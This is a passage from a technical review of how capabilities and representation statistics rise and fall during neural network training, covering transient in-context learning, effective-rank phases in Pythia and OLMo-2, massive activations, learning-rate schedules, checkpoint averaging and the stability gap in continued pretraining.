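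Each training sequence gave a 12-layer transformer eight labeled images of handwritten characters and a ninth image to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the examples or remember it. The test for copying used two classes per sequence and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so remembering labels from training didn't help.

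Accuracy on this test rose above chance and later declined. Earlier researchers had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, and had seen no decline in this setting. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. Making the network wider or using more classes slowed the decline, but making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Moderate L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, seemed to prevent the decline throughout training.

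Singh and colleagues suspected that copying and memory were competing for space in the network. They found some support for this when weight decay preserved in-context learning if applied to the multilayer perceptrons or the image encoder, where they expected memorized labels to be stored, but not if applied only to attention.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at a smaller transformer, which had two attention layers and saw only two labelled images before the one it had to label. In-context learning faded again, but the memory that replaced it still depended on the prompt. The network remembered which label went with each class, but could use that memory only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even beside the wrong image.

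A test with swapped labels distinguished copying labels from the prompt from recalling them from training. Suppose class X was always labeled 24 in training and class Y was always labeled 25. The prompt labels an image of X as 25 and one of Y as 24, then asks about another X. Copying gives 25, and recall gives 24. The network at first gave the copied label and eventually the recalled one. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

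The second layer did nearly the same thing throughout training, copying a label from the prompt to the output. Heads in the first layer initially attended to the preceding token, which linked each label to its image, and later to the current token. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into checkpoints from after the initial plateau, behaviour hardly changed. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, behaviour stopped changing.

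The strategy that eventually replaced in-context learning had also helped it form. A network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve plateaued for a long time, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had finished the ordinary training.

### A model of competing strategies

Singh and colleagues captured this mixture of cooperation and competition with four vectors trained by gradient descent on the loss

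$$L = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes taking every product of the vectors' entries, and stars mark target values. In-context learning requires $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the competing mechanism requires $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer. The last term penalizes the network for having both $a$ and $d$, as if the first layer could not do both jobs.

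If $b$ and $c$ are correct, the network could stop with $a = a^*$ and $d = 0$. The first bracket is then $\mu$, leaving a positive loss of $\mu$ times the squared size of the missing rival. With $d = d^*$ and $a = 0$, the loss is zero. The network therefore eventually settles on the rival, but learns it more slowly because Singh and colleagues gave $d$ 160 entries and $a$ only 20. In the simulation, in-context learning forms first and then fades.

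The rival strategy also got slightly worse for a while, just as in-context learning was almost complete. The researchers then checked the loss curves of the real transformer and found a similar temporary setback, which they do not fully understand. In the same training run, in-context learning later regressed lastingly as the rival replaced it.

If $\mu$ is zero, both strategies can reach zero loss and the faster one stays. To approximate this in a real network, Singh and colleagues put an exact copy of the final image among the examples, which made matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

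In both this work and the name task, mechanisms developed at different speeds while the training loss fell. The outcomes may differ because of what training continued to reward. In Pythia, suppression can work alongside copying, and a preference for the wrong name still raises the loss on ordinary text. Training on the labelled images did not penalize the disappearance of in-context learning, because the model could also give the correct label from memory. This cannot be the full explanation, since Dahiya and Blondin's two web-text models were trained under much the same penalty as Pythia and did not develop a strong preference for the correct name.

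Neither paper on in-context learning tested a large language model. The 2023 paper suggests that natural language may delay the decline because it has many rare words, and that small models trained for an unusually long time could be at risk of it.

### Suppressing a useful structure early in training

If early mechanisms can hold back later ones, delaying an early mechanism might help. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested this with BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads come to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This pattern, which the paper calls syntactic attention structure, forms abruptly during a steep drop in the loss, and scores on a grammar test start to rise sharply soon afterwards.

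To control it, they added a term to BERT's usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{related pairs } (i,j)} \gamma_{ij},$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the strongest attention that any head pays between the related words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Language tasks after fine-tuning | Grammar test |
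|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training harmed the model's grammar, which is evidence that the model needs it. Comparing finished models would not have revealed this, because the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammatical ability across ordinary runs with different random seeds. The term added to suppress the structure could also have disrupted other information that passes between related words, so the result may not concern syntax alone.

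Brief suppression lowered the loss slightly but did not significantly improve the other two scores, and its advantages were no longer significant after longer training. The original claim that suppression improves the model therefore holds only for a limited period.

When the suppression ended mattered more. BERT began to learn a different strategy at about step 6,000 while syntactic attention was suppressed. If suppression ended well before then, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than in an ordinary run. If it ended long afterwards, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never happened. Chen and colleagues' models were worst on every measure when suppression ended while the alternative strategy was still forming.

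## Expansion and collapse of representations

Researchers can compute effective rank, the number of directions a model's representations use in practice, without knowing the model's mechanisms, whereas they can track a copying head only after they have found it. During language model pretraining, effective rank falls, rises and falls again while the loss keeps declining. Much of the improvement in answering factual questions comes during the second fall.

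### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo-2 models. For each passage, they kept the last layer's vector at the last token. They measured the effective rank of these vectors and how quickly their variance shrinks from the strongest direction to the weakest. The variance along the $i$-th strongest direction was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if $\alpha$ is 2, it has a hundredth.

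Li and colleagues found that effective rank changed in three phases during pretraining. It collapsed while the learning rate was still rising to its full value ("warmup"), then grew two- to threefold ("entropy-seeking"), and later shrank as variance became concentrated in the strongest directions ("compression-seeking"). These phases appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in intermediate layers as well as the last one. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training, so a contraction does not mean that pretraining is nearly over.

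During the early collapse, the models also produced poor text. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B continued one prompt by repeating "dark" over and over, which Li and colleagues link to the collapse. Gopalani and Hu's small transformers also repeated tokens early in training, but their learning rate was constant, so repetition can occur without a rising learning rate.

Other measures show parts of the same sequence. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that a different measure of dimension in Pythia 1.4B dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) measures the ratio of the spread of Pythia's representations within clusters of similar tokens to the distance between clusters. This ratio was lowest between steps 256 and 1,000, at 3.1 to 4.9 depending on the model, and ended at 4.8 to 9.0. The clusters became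 looser after the early collapse, while the loss on unseen text fell throughout.

The evidence for a later contraction is less consistent in small models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes expansion and compression in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, but little compression in the smaller SmolLM2 models. This may be partly because the first saved checkpoints of those smaller models come fairly late in training.

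### What improves as the rank changes

To find out what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an "∞-gram" model. This model finds the longest piece of the preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the matching piece was at most four tokens long in 72 percent of cases. Agreement between the two models therefore mainly measures how well Pythia has memorized short phrases.

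Agreement, the memorization score, rose during the expansion and peaked towards its end. It then levelled off or fell slightly, while Pythia's accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply, mostly during the contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both phases.

In each of six models, SciQ accuracy was negatively correlated with effective rank across checkpoints (−0.62 to −0.89). Garrido and colleagues linked higher rank to better results, but in finished image networks rather than checkpoints from one training run. The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because accuracy rises over most of training and anything that declines over the same period will be negatively correlated with it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mainly correlational.

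Their test of individual directions is more informative. Removing the ten strongest directions from Pythia 1B's representations barely changed SciQ accuracy, which went from 83.8 to 84.9 percent. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 22.5 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The weaker directions were therefore enough for the task. A contraction reduces the weaker directions' share of the variance, but that can happen because the strong directions grow, without any loss of information.

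### A small model that expands and contracts

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a model simple enough to analyse. It multiplies an input by one matrix to get $d$ features, then multiplies the features by another to get a logit for each class, and it learns by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. All three phases appeared only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer features than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more frequent than others and the models represent a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens with vectors of only hundreds or thousands of numbers.

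The model separates the common classes first. As it becomes more confident about them, its features spread out and effective rank rises. The rare classes then begin to separate, but no unused dimensions are left for them, so the model reuses existing directions. The strongest direction grows fastest, and effective rank falls.

Li and colleagues proved that the size $\sigma_i$ of each direction in the features changes at a rate proportional to itself:

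$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures how strongly the model's current errors push that direction to grow. This resembles the growth of the product of two small weights near a saddle point.

The equation produces a contraction only if $g$ is larger along the stronger direction. This was true in the simulation, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Suppose two directions have sizes 2 and 1, so that their variances are in the ratio 4 to 1 and the effective rank is 1.65. If $g$ is the same for both, they might grow to 4 and 2, which leaves the ratio and the rank unchanged. If $g$ is larger for the first, they might grow to 4 and 1.5, which lowers the rank to 1.45.

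In Li and colleagues' controls, the contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common or when there were enough features for every class. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, effective rank rose steadily and levelled off. These controls show which conditions produce contraction in the simplified model, but a transformer could also lose rank in other ways. The theory assumes linear features and that learning one example does not affect the output for another. An early collapse can happen without cross-entropy or a shortage of features, as it did in the two-mode linear network near a saddle point, which lost most of its effective rank.

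### Changes in rank after pretraining

Li and colleagues saw effective rank rise during fine-tuning on instructions. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, it kept rising during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers.

The effect of reinforcement learning on performance depended on how many attempts the model got. On problems from a mathematics competition, the model trained for 2,400 steps solved more than its predecessor when given 16 attempts at each problem, but fewer when given 256. The trained model seemed to have become more reliable on some problems while losing the variety needed to find rare solutions to others. Whether this counts as a regression depends on how people will use the model, so it cannot be determined from effective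 rank.

The evidence that fine-tuning made models less robust comes from successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one set of conversations. Checkpoints with longer pretraining had higher effective rank and lower loss on similar conversations, but higher loss on a different set of instructions. When a language model compared their answers with those of a version fine-tuned on that second set, their win rate fell from 14 to 9 percent as pretraining lengthened. Longer pretraining changes much more than rank, so the experiment does not show that the higher rank made the model less robust.

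Falling rank can also accompany damage, as it did in the language model that forgot text when trained on time series. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* reports that the model's early and late layers lost rank while its middle layers gained it. The model's average effective rank on time-series inputs fell only moderately, which obscured these opposite changes.

### Small networks that fall to low rank

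Studies of language models usually follow a few successful runs, so they give little idea of how often a network with low rank recovers. Gowda and Mittal trained 4,084 small networks, many of which failed. Each had to learn a linear function with 64 inputs and 64 outputs from 32 examples. The runs differed in depth, activation function, optimizer, starting weights and other settings.

At selected points in training, they recorded the lowest stable rank of any layer. They counted a run as having low rank if this value was ever 1.5 or less, and as having recovered if it ended above 1.5 and more than 0.1 above its minimum. They separately classified runs that stayed near a single direction, by both stable and effective rank, as destructive representation collapse.

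| Stable rank of the lowest layer | Runs | Final loss below 0.001 | Median final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always above 1.5 | 1,746 | 35.1% | 0.089 |
| Low, then recovered | 187 | 82.9% | 0.00001 |
| Low at the end, with some variety left | 1,045 | 41.0% | 0.022 |
| Stuck near a single direction | 1,106 | 0.9% | 0.37 |

Of the 2,338 runs that ever had low rank, only 187 (8 percent) recovered. Of those, 83 percent reached the strict loss target, compared with 27 percent of all other runs.

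Recovery was therefore a good sign, but a network could succeed without it. The percentages in the table imply that 593 of the low-rank runs reached the target and that 438 of those never recovered. Anyone who waited for a recovery before trusting a run would have rejected about three-quarters of these successful runs.

The 8 percent also doesn't measure a healthy network's chance of recovering from a collapse. When Gowda and Mittal repeated most of the experiment with three random seeds, 2,846 of 6,804 runs ended up stuck near a single direction, and all of them were already there after one training step. Half of the runs had deliberately started with weight matrices of rank one, and 54 percent of those got stuck, compared with 29 percent of runs with ordinary starting weights. So most of the failures were networks that never escaped a bad start.

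Residual connections, which transformers use to add a layer's input to its output, made this less common. Only 9 percent of networks with them got stuck near a single direction, compared with 44 percent of similar networks without them. Gowda and Mittal describe recovery as about equally rare in both, at 5.3 and 3.8 percent, but these are shares of all runs. Among runs that ever had low rank, their figures imply that about 12 percent recovered with residual connections and 6 percent without.

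Other settings explain much of the difference between successful and failed runs. For example, networks trained with Adam did far better than those trained with ordinary gradient descent. A statistical model given only a run's settings scored a successful run above a failed one 94.6 percent of the time. Adding the full history of the run's rank raised this to 96.6 percent. Because that history includes the end of training, the 2-point gain is not evidence that rank can forecast a run's outcome.

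### A forecast from the first quarter of training

Gowda and Mittal also forecast which runs would succeed, using only information available after 250 of 1,000 passes through the data. They divided 2,268 runs into those whose rank had never been low, those whose rank had begun to recover and those that were still stuck. Of the 618 that had begun to recover, 35.8 percent eventually succeeded, compared with 4.9 percent of the 930 that were stuck. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 10.6 times higher in the recovering group.

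The ratio stayed between 7.4 and 15.7 across the thresholds tested for collapse and recovery, so it does not depend on one particular choice. But it is not adjusted for the optimizer, depth or other settings, which could account for part of it. The forecast is also much less certain than the 83 percent success rate suggests, because that rate applies to runs known to have recovered by the end. Nearly two-thirds of the runs that had begun to recover by the first quarter still failed.

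Being stuck was the more reliable signal, but about 46 of the 930 stuck runs later succeeded, and stopping all 930 would have lost them. Gowda and Mittal suggest that rank might help identify runs that will fail, but they have not tested it as a rule for stopping early.

### Image networks

The relationship was different when Gowda and Mittal trained 306 image networks on CIFAR-10. Among 192 convolutional networks without residual connections, 18 kept a high stable rank, and all 18 failed. Each had 32 layers and a sine activation function, and their gradients had shrunk to exactly zero. Their representations remained varied because they had stopped learning. Rank alone would have made these networks look healthy, but checking the gradients would have revealed the problem.

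Another 41 of the 192 networks had representations stuck near a single direction, and all 41 performed at chance. This agrees with the results from the small networks, but it is not an independent test, because Gowda and Mittal used the same runs to choose their definition of destructive collapse. The remaining networks had low stable rank for at least part of training, and some reached about 91 percent accuracy.

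One network scored 90.35 percent even though its lowest layer had a stable rank of only 1.05. The effective rank was above 10 in every layer, so weaker directions could have carried the information. Gowda and Mittal's formula for stable rank also does not subtract the average representation, so a large vector shared by all images could have kept the value close to 1.

Among vision transformers, networks that had never had low rank by a quarter of the way through training succeeded most often (28 of 31). Of those that had begun to recover, 11 of 15 succeeded, and both stuck networks failed. In the small networks, recovering had a large advantage over never falling to low rank, but that advantage did not appear in the vision transformers.

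### A few very large activations

A handful of extreme values can also change the rank. In transformers, a few coordinates of the vector at one token, usually the first, become hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical activation. These massive activations hardly vary between inputs and are associated with attention heads that send unneeded attention to that token.

A single very large activation can distort a measure of rank. Suppose 1,000 token vectors vary equally along 100 directions, with a variance of 1 along each, so their effective and stable ranks are both 100. If one token also has a value of 1,000 along a new direction where the others are zero, the effective rank falls to about 2.1 and the stable rank to 1.1, although the other 999 vectors have not changed. Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using only the last token of each passage.

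Massive activations develop during training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median across Pythia's checkpoints. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio peaked within about 60,000 steps and then declined, while in the middle layers it was still rising when training ended.

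However, the ratio can be misleading because it also rises when the massive activation shrinks more slowly than the median. In one layer of a 51-million-parameter model trained for *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), the ratio rose throughout training to about 400, even though the massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank.

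They traced the general rise and fall in the size of activations to weight decay. When they continued training from a checkpoint near the peak without weight decay, the median activation kept growing. With weight decay, it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate also declined. The largest activation was noisier and only levelled off at a constant learning rate. Its peak height was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay.

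In the standard run, the weights that produce the massive activation kept growing while the activation declined, so weight decay did not simply shrink those weights. McClendon and colleagues have not explained why this happened. It is safer for someone overseeing training to record the largest and median activations separately.

### Early information that is later discarded

A network may also learn something useful and then remove it. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images from ten numbered classes, such as cats and trucks, to output only whether the class number was odd or even. The network never received the class names. At each stage, the researchers trained a separate small network to identify the class from the last layer's representation and measured how much information about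 the class it could extract.

Information about the ten classes increased at first. From around the hundredth pass through the data, it fell until the representation contained nothing about the classes except whether their number was odd or even. Accuracy on the odd–even task rose over the same period. Distinguishing cats from trucks was apparently a step towards the odd–even answer, and the last layer no longer needed that distinction once the network had the answer. Naidu and colleagues' quiet features faded in a similar way.

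This pattern depended on the training settings. The network discarded the information only with batches of 128 images or fewer and a fairly high learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, it kept the information and ended with slightly lower accuracy, 95.8 percent compared with more than 96 percent at higher rates. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, the information did not visibly rise and fall. Training that network on the 100 classes first and on the groups afterwards raised its final accuracy from 83.5 to 85.6 percent. In a simpler colour-matching task, however, early training on irrelevant information worsened the results.

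### How to interpret a change in rank

Rank is most informative when it is near its minimum. If the representations of all images lie almost along one line, a classifier cannot distinguish ten classes well, and the networks in this state on CIFAR-10 all failed. When rank is higher, an overseer also has to check scores on relevant tasks and the size of the gradients, which shows whether the network is still learning.

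Even a fall and recovery at the expected time may reveal little about a particular ability. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks, including sorting, addition and multiplication. Effective rank fell sharply on every task within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. On the hard tasks, accuracy rose only afterwards. Billa treats the fall in rank as a precursor of success, but a fall that happens at the start of every task will always precede success on the tasks that take longest to learn. The lowest rank reached on each hard task did not predict which one the network would learn first.

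On prompts that required logical deduction, effective rank reached its low point at step 32 in both Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, and recovered by step 1,000. Pythia 2.8B eventually got 50 percent of the problems right, while Pythia 410M reached 28 percent and then dropped to 4 percent. The early recovery therefore did not indicate which model would keep improving.

Measured changes in rank also depend on the layer. In Billa's networks, the last layers lost the most rank. When rank was lowest during training on modular arithmetic, an eight-layer network had an effective rank of 14.8 in its first layer and 2.3 in its last. After the network had learned the task, the middle layers regained rank but the last layer remained compressed, so measuring only the last layer would have missed most of the recovery.

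A curve that never changes may be an error. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* set out to measure eight checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B, but at first the finished model loaded every time. The researchers noticed because the measurements were identical, and they now check that the weights differ before comparing checkpoints.

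## Temporary losses when the learning rate or the data changes

Effective rank in Pythia and OLMo-2 collapses early in training, while the learning rate is still rising. Some bends in a curve may therefore come from the training schedule, which sets the learning rate and the data for each step. Engineers choose the schedule, so they can check whether a regression began when the learning rate or data changed, provided they recorded the settings and tested the model often enough to catch the drop.

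### Progress hidden by a high learning rate

Many language models are trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls quickly at the end. During the constant phase, the loss is higher than under a schedule that lowers the rate gradually, but it drops sharply in the final decay and often ends lower.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss to a valley with steep hillsides and a river that descends gently along the bottom. The random choice of examples in each batch bounces the weights between the hillsides. A high learning rate throws them higher up the hillsides but also carries them downstream faster. When the rate falls, the weights settle near the river, and the loss drops to a level that reflects how far downstream they have travelled.

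Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first has loss $\tfrac12 y^2$, where $y$ is its distance from the river, and its gradient contains random noise with variance 1. The second moves downstream, where the loss falls by 0.01 per unit of distance. With learning rate $\eta$, the noise eventually adds an average of

$$\frac{\eta}{2(2-\eta)}$$

to the loss, while movement downstream removes $0.0001\,\eta$ at every step. The table starts from a loss of 1 and shows the average after 2,000 steps. The last row adds a short period for the weights to settle.

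| Learning rate | Removed downstream | Added by noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 1.006 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.983 |

At step 2,000, the run with the higher rate has a slightly higher loss, although it has travelled ten times as far. Conversely, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase the loss by about 0.024 within roughly 20 steps without undoing any progress.

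Wen and colleagues found signs of such a valley in real language models. Along a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the checkpoints were on opposite sides of a valley. Between two checkpoints from the decay phase, it fell smoothly. Their proofs assume a single river that bends slowly, and they present the valley as a conjecture about language models. Their account also describes only the loss, so it doesn't guarantee that a geometric statistic or a circuit score will recover when the learning rate falls.

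### Averaging checkpoints instead

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can remove much of the same noise while the learning rate stays high. In the two-weight example, the average of ten widely spaced checkpoints has a tenth of the variance across the valley, so the noise adds 0.003 to the loss instead of 0.026. If the checkpoints are 50 steps apart, the average also lags 225 steps behind the newest one, which adds about 0.002 to the loss. *WSM* (2025) generalizes this approach by converting schedules for lowering the learning rate into approximately equivalent weighted averages of checkpoints.

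The largest published test is *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team. Averaging checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6 in a model with 13 billion parameters and from 54.3 to 61.6 in one with 100 billion. The team also split a run of the smaller model in two after 1.4 trillion tokens, keeping the learning rate constant in one branch for another 250 billion tokens and lowering it in the other. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch did better than the other branch at first and about as well later.

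Averaging checkpoints too early in training or too far apart can lower scores. After 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the unaveraged model, probably because they included weights from a much less developed stage. The best spacing for the 13-billion-parameter model was about 8 billion tokens.

In later reports, too, averaging checkpoints helps most while the learning rate is high. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it improved the mean score on 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 points during the constant phase, and the advantage shrank as the rate fell. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small gains from averaging after the rate had been lowered. Averaging can still help at that stage. The final Nemotron base model was an average over 500 billion tokens, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that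 averaging the last six checkpoints, only 1.6 billion tokens apart, produced a model that beat all six.

Averaging also shows how much of a drop is ordinary fluctuation. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores rose and fell throughout training, the models' answers to many individual questions switched between right and wrong, and larger models were not consistently steadier. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, its multiple-choice score averaged 50.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so a three-point fall between two checkpoints would be unremarkable.

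Nishida and colleagues prove that averaging models' weights makes scores steadier, under the approximation that a small change in the weights changes the score proportionally. But under that approximation, the averaged model scores no better than the original models do on average. The gains on HumanEval must therefore come from curvature that the approximation ignores, as in a valley where the midpoint is lower than both sides.

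### The stability gap

A change of data can cause a much larger drop. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained a network on 100 classes of images, split into 20 groups that it learned one at a time. The network also kept revisiting a small store of earlier images, a common defence against forgetting called replay. At the end of training, average accuracy over all groups was 32.9 percent. But tests after every training step showed that the lowest accuracy on each earlier group averaged only 0.5 percent. Accuracy collapsed after each switch to a new group and then partly recovered, a pattern the researchers named the stability gap. Earlier researchers had missed it because they tested only after the network finished each group.

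The proposed explanation is that the gradients are imbalanced. Just after a switch, the new data produces large gradients, while the old data, which the network already handles well, produces gradients too small to protect the old ability until it starts to fail.

This can happen even when training includes all the old data and one solution works for both tasks. Suppose the old task has loss $\tfrac12(x-y)^2$ and the new one has loss $5(x-1)^2$. Training starts at $x=y=0$, where the old loss is zero, and uses gradient descent on the sum of the two losses.

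| Time | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.002 |

The new task quickly pulls $x$ towards 1, and $y$ follows only once the two differ. The total loss never rises, and both losses eventually reach zero. Real networks behave similarly. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports severe drops even when all earlier data stayed in the training mix.

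De Lange and colleagues found a larger gap when successive tasks were less alike, but *Chunking* (2023) reports sudden drops even when each new portion of data came from the same distribution as the last. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) found the gap in reinforcement learning too, where recovery was sometimes complete and sometimes partial. *STABLE* (2026) reduced forgetting with an optimizer that restrains the weights more strongly after a switch, which suggests that much of the lasting loss begins soon after the switch.

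### Drops in continued pretraining

Developers often adapt a finished language model by continuing its pretraining on new material, such as medical text. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of medical text. Its scores on medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed their starting level. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on medical text improved throughout. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model was gaining medical knowledge while temporarily losing its ability to follow the format of a task. Its scores on general common-sense tasks also fell and recovered, which fits this explanation. They tested the model only every 5 billion tokens, so the true low point could have been lower and much earlier.

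Recovery can also be far from complete. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained Llama 2 7B for 10,000 steps on Basque, with and without English. They measured in-context learning with prompts that require no knowledge of Basque. For example, a prompt shows three lists of numbers, each followed by its largest member, and then a fourth list whose largest member the model must give.

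| Training data | Perplexity in Basque | Basque tasks | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| 20% English throughout | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| English in the first tenth only | 3.08 | 35.1% | 42.9% |

When the model trained on Basque alone, in-context learning fell to nearly zero within the first few steps and recovered to less than half its original level. The perplexity curves with and without English looked alike, and accuracy on Basque tasks did not clearly differ between the two runs until about step 3,000, so the in-context test revealed the problem much earlier.

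The weights also moved further in the first 10 steps without English than in the whole mixed run. Restricting their movement with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, preserved in-context learning but barely improved the Basque scores, so a small movement doesn't prove that the adaptation is working.

Mixing in old data is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough. Llama 3.1 8B ended with almost the same in-context score after training on Basque alone (41.2 percent, from 41.3). Llama 2 7B fell to 32.6 percent after training on Arabic, even with English data mixed in. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) reports that developers commonly keep 5 to 15 percent of the earlier material, but that the gap remains "theoretically underexplained".

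### Separating the two causes

Continued pretraining often begins with a rise in the learning rate, so both causes can act at once. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, separated them by also continuing to train on the original data with the same learning rates. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the data. For models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, this effect on the loss followed

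$$\Delta L = B\left(1 - (1 + E\,S)^{-\beta}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps since the switch, and $B$, $E$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The penalty on old material grows quickly at first and levels off at $B$. Meanwhile, the loss can keep falling because training continues.

If $B$ is 0.3 and further training would lower the loss by 0.4, the loss on old material ends 0.1 below its starting point. If further training would lower it by only 0.2, it ends 0.1 above. Wang and colleagues accordingly saw three patterns: the loss on old data rose continuously, rose and partly recovered, or rose and then fell below its original value. A well-trained model has little left to gain, so it is less likely to recover fully. However, the law predicts loss, not task scores, and Guo and Elhady and their colleagues found that task scores dropped while loss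 on the new text was improving.

### Circuits that shift in the final phase

Schedules can also affect interpretability measures. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. For each prompt, they selected the 10 percent of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons that mattered most to the answer. They measured circuit reuse, the share of these components that were also selected for at least 95 percent of prompts in the same task.

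Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 percent depending on the task. Most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main run, reuse was 19 to 26 percent on the task of choosing between two names and at most 19 percent on the others. High early reuse did not indicate competence, because accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks stayed near chance for most of the run.

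Reuse changed again in two final runs of about 51 billion tokens each. On multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, it rose to between 30 and 33 percent, while accuracy rose from 38 to 98 percent. On the name task, reuse fell to 7 percent. A larger circuit for that task also became less important. The extra loss from removing it, compared with removing random components, fell from 50–70 percent of the model's accuracy to 9–13 percent. Both runs lowered the learning rate and switched to curated data at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the checkpoints which change was responsible.

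### Matching metrics to schedules in Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller record for Steerling-8B, a model that learns to fill in masked tokens. Most of each prediction passes through two sets of features: 33,732 concepts with human-readable labels and about 100,000 unlabelled ones. The concept independence loss rises when the two sets carry overlapping information.

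Two regressions appeared during the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. Independence loss stayed low for two-thirds of the run and then rose sharply, to about 2.7. The developers expected some of these problems to correct themselves and continued training.

Afterwards, they plotted the metrics against the schedules. The typical share of masked tokens had risen steadily from 20 to 80 percent, and MMLU scores began to decline around when that share passed 50 percent. Independence loss rose once masking was heavy and the model was relying more on its own predicted concepts than on the correct ones supplied in training.

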